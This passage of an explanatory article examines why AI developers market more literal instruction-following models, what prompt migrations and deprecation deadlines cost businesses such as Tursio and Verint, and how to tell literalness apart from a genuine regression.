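| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Most reliable yet, with "surgical precision" | Three benchmarks in the release post | Remove contradictions and soften emphatic wording |
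| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | "Excellent at instruction-following" | No scores in the guide | Check for conflicts, and tell agents to act on vague requests |
| GPT-5.4 | By March 2026 | Better than GPT-5.2, especially with an explicit contract | Observed behaviour, "not guarantees" | State the scope of each instruction |
| GPT-5.5 | By April 2026 | Reads prompts in a "literal and thorough manner" | None in the guide | Start from the smallest prompt that keeps the requirements |
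| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Infers the user's goal better | None for intent; internal tests for shorter prompts | Cut repetition and define which actions need approval |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Follows instructions and understands intent better | No scores for either in the guide | Audit skills and AGENTS.md files, and say when to proceed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | No claim of literalness; may wait for confirmation | Behaviour that OpenAI has seen | Allow reasonable, reversible assumptions |

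## Why do developers advertise literalness, and who bears the cost?

Literalness appeals mainly to businesses that call a model thousands of times a day without anyone reading the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic want those customers, and software is easier to build on a model that infers less from a prompt. But whenever a new model interprets their prompts differently, these customers have to retest them and sometimes rewrite them, often by a deadline the seller sets.

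### Why businesses pay for predictable output

OpenAI based the categories of its internal instruction-following test on feedback from developers. In the GPT-4.1 release post, it gave a commercial reason for better instruction following, writing that it "enables new applications previously limited by poor reliability". If a shop can't trust a model to follow its refund policy, it won't let the model answer customers, and OpenAI can't sell the shop those API calls.

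OpenAI's argument is about reliability, but Anthropic argues for literalness itself. Anthropic says the upside in Opus 4.8 is "precision and less thrash", and recommends it for carefully tuned prompts, data extraction and pipelines.

Small errors add up in a pipeline. Tursio's search product, for example, handles thousands of queries a day, and each query triggers 33 model calls on average, according to Tripathi and colleagues. If every call needed a guess that was right 99% of the time, errors were independent, and one wrong guess spoiled the answer, only about 72% of queries would succeed. Most real calls are probably less fragile than that, but a company running such a pipeline still has good reason to prefer a model that guesses less.

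A literal model still makes mistakes, but they should be more consistent and so easier to catch in testing. Yang and colleagues found that when prompts left out a requirement, how often models met it varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as when the requirement was stated. A developer who relies on the model to guess a requirement can therefore lose that behavior by editing an unrelated line of the prompt.

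Yang and colleagues point out that casual users' prompts, by contrast, are typically one-off and succeed if they yield a single satisfactory response. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe can read the answer, see whether it is what they wanted, and ask again if it isn't. Having the model guess at unstated details saves them some typing, at the risk of losing a few seconds if it guesses wrong.

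OpenAI first released GPT-4.1 only through the API, where most customers were developers. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in all its products at once, so people typing one-line requests into the chat app got the same literal model as companies running pipelines.

### Sixty days to move

A developer who is happy with a model can't keep it indefinitely. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to ensure capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that "users who value specific models must migrate". Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available.

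Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. In 2026 it announced five sets of retirements, each 60 to 62 days ahead. The latest is for Opus 4.5, which it will retire on 22 January 2027, so users have to test a replacement over the year-end holidays. Tursio's first prompt migration took a couple of months, which would have used up the whole notice period. OpenAI's standard minimum is six months, but it gave GPT-4.1 users only three.

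Companies that build on these models may set earlier deadlines for their own users. GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026) announced the model's removal from the Copilot coding assistant on 1 June, more than seven months before OpenAI's shutdown date. GitHub suggested GPT-5.5 as a replacement, which OpenAI also describes as literal. The automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after 15 June. Customers who had forgotten about such a workflow would have had to find it before they could update it.

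Casey and colleagues report that Verint has had to replace models roughly every 12 months, and that each withdrawal affects every product built on the model. Verint has more than a dozen such products. There seems to be no published estimate of the total work for such a company. If each migration took two weeks, as Tursio's later ones did, migrating a dozen products one after another would take about 24 weeks a year.

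Testing would take up much of that time. To replace Claude 3 Haiku in one product, Verint compared 11 candidate models, and three people checked 146 answers by hand to see how far they could trust the automatic graders. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as correct and had to write rules for borderline cases as they went.

A developer can also lose business when it retires a model. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most accurate answers of Verint's five finalists, but it was expensive and unavailable in several regions that Verint serves. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work with files, so Anthropic lost the product's business.

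Developers sometimes have to move their tests as well. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals dashboard, which tests prompts and models, and for its service for storing reusable prompts. It recommended a tool called Promptfoo as a replacement for Evals.

### Can a coding agent do the migration?

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tools that automate part of the migration work. A developer using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can type a one-line command to migrate a project to GPT-6. Anthropic has a similar command in Claude Code, where Claude reviews the developer's code and helps update model names, prompts and effort settings. Anthropic announced in *La competenza Claude API adesso è su CodeRabbit, JetBrains, Resolve AI* (2026), published 13 days after Opus 4.7, that four other toolmakers were including the same feature.

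Denis Shiryaev of JetBrains, one of the four, described the result as a more solid first pass. His examples were model names, settings for hidden reasoning, obsolete parameters and effort levels. An agent can look all of these up in Anthropic's documentation, but not a rule that nobody wrote down. If the gardening app's old model exempted lists from the three-sentence limit, an agent that sees only the prompt can't tell that the exemption existed. It would need saved answers from the old model or a developer who remembers them.

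OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* tells coding agents to run the new model on the old prompt first, and to change the wording only to fix measured failures. The agent must not simply replace the model's name, which is what most developers in Kim's study seem to have done. OpenAI also warns that "giant prompt rewrites" make it impossible to tell what caused a regression. A few months earlier, it had told developers to treat GPT-5.5 as "not a drop-in replacement" and to begin with a fresh baseline. A team that followed both pieces of advice would have rebuilt its prompts for GPT-5.5, then changed them as little as possible for GPT-5.6 Sol.

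Literalness accounts for only part of the work of moving to a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* calls the move from Fable 5.1 "mostly drop-in", but it describes four changes that can break a developer's code and includes a ten-item checklist. Only the last item on the checklist is about the wording of prompts and other instructions.

### Anthropic's "perpetual back-and-forth"

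If models became steadily more literal, developers would only have to spell out their prompts once. Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's models haven't become steadily more literal. Every, a media and software company, tested Opus 4.7 for a day after its release and invited Alex Albert, a researcher at Anthropic, to join its livestream. Albert confirmed that Opus 4.6 had been doing some of the prompt writing for users, and that Opus 4.7 did not.

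He also described how Anthropic had adjusted its models over the previous year:

| Model | Albert's description, as reported by Every |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Too eager |
| Opus 4 | Dialled back |
| Opus 4.6 | Doing too much |
| Opus 4.7 | Reined in again |

Every counts four re-tunings, though the list contains only three changes of direction. According to Every, Albert said the pattern was deliberate and called it a "perpetual back-and-forth".

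Every's word "deliberate" could mean that Anthropic plans to alternate between eager and restrained models, or that it corrects each model on purpose after the last one went too far. The second reading seems more likely, because "too eager" and "doing too much" sound like faults. Either way, customers who tune a prompt to one Claude model may have to undo that work for a later one. For example, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article about Opus 5, reports that Anthropic advises developers to drop their old instructions about checking work, because those instructions make Opus 5 check too much.

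Every's staff disagreed about whether Opus 4.7 was worth the trouble. Kieran Klaassen, who uses Claude for programming, called it a bigger step than the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Dan Shipper, the chief executive, wrote that it "breaks a lot of existing prompts" and seemed less emotionally intelligent, though he suspected it had strengths that would take weeks to find.

Brandon Gell, the chief operating officer, decided to stay with Opus 4.6. A month earlier, it had flagged an error in the company's accounts that would have made one product look wildly unprofitable, although he hadn't asked it to check. When he ran the same analysis on Opus 4.7, he got a correct summary without the kind of warning he thought Opus 4.6 would have added. This was one informal trial, and Gell doesn't say that he ran Opus 4.6 again for comparison. But it shows how a literal model can leave its user worse off,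 because nobody can write a specific instruction about an error they don't know exists. Anthropic has promised to keep Opus 4.6 in its API until at least 5 February 2027, so it may not be available after that.

### Does "more literal" excuse a worse model?

Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that users had been complaining for weeks before the release that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse. Some writers then defended the new model by citing its literalness. Huryn called the benchmark results "a trade, not a regression". The marketing site i-SCOOP told readers whose prompts had stopped working, "The model did not get worse. It got more literal."

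Tripathi and colleagues, by contrast, called GPT-4.1's need for explicit instructions "a step back" from the implicit understanding of GPT-4-32k. For developers who relied on that understanding, the model's greater literalness was a regression.

A broader objection, which none of these writers makes, is that a company that calls its model more literal can blame almost any regression on the customer's prompt. If an answer omits something useful, the company can say the customer should have asked for it. Anthropic's explanation of falling bug counts in code review is open to this objection, because the company blamed the customer's harness without publishing figures.

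Customers may have to change their prompts even when a model becomes less likely to follow instructions. Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 kept thinking despite such an instruction when effort was set to medium or higher. Anthropic advises deleting the instruction and lowering the effort setting.

The reply is that a warning is better than none, because without it developers would have had to work out for themselves why a prompt had stopped working. Some would have blamed the model for a gap in the prompt that they could fix with one sentence. Anthropic also doesn't always blame the prompt. A week after releasing Opus 4.7, it admitted that three faults of its own had made Claude Code worse.

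Customers can also check the claim by writing an old prompt's unstated rules into a second version, then running both versions on the old and new models. The table uses invented figures for the share of correct answers.

| | Old prompt | Old prompt with the unstated rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 95% |
| New model, if it is only more literal | 85% | 95% |
| New model, if it is only worse | 85% | 86% |

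OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5.6 includes three of these four combinations but omits the old model with the new prompt. That combination is worth testing because Yang and colleagues found that long lists of rules can themselves make a model less accurate. If the old model's score also falls with the new prompt, the extra text is doing some harm.

Tursio's results look like the second row, since its new prompts fixed every failure on GPT-4.1. But this doesn't prove that literalness caused the failures, because the prompts also fixed errors that had little to do with it. GPT-4.1 had invented database columns and treated one called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. A cleaner test would add only the missing rules to the old prompts.

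Gell could try something similar with one general line, such as "Tell me if anything in these accounts looks wrong." If Opus 4.7 then found the kind of error that Opus 4.6 had caught, it probably missed it before because it was following instructions literally. If it still missed the error, it may be worse at detecting errors of this kind.

The check takes time and money, and a customer who waits until the old model is gone can run only half of it. OpenAI and Anthropic could run it before release and publish the results. Both have published tests of rewritten prompts, but neither test focused on unstated rules.
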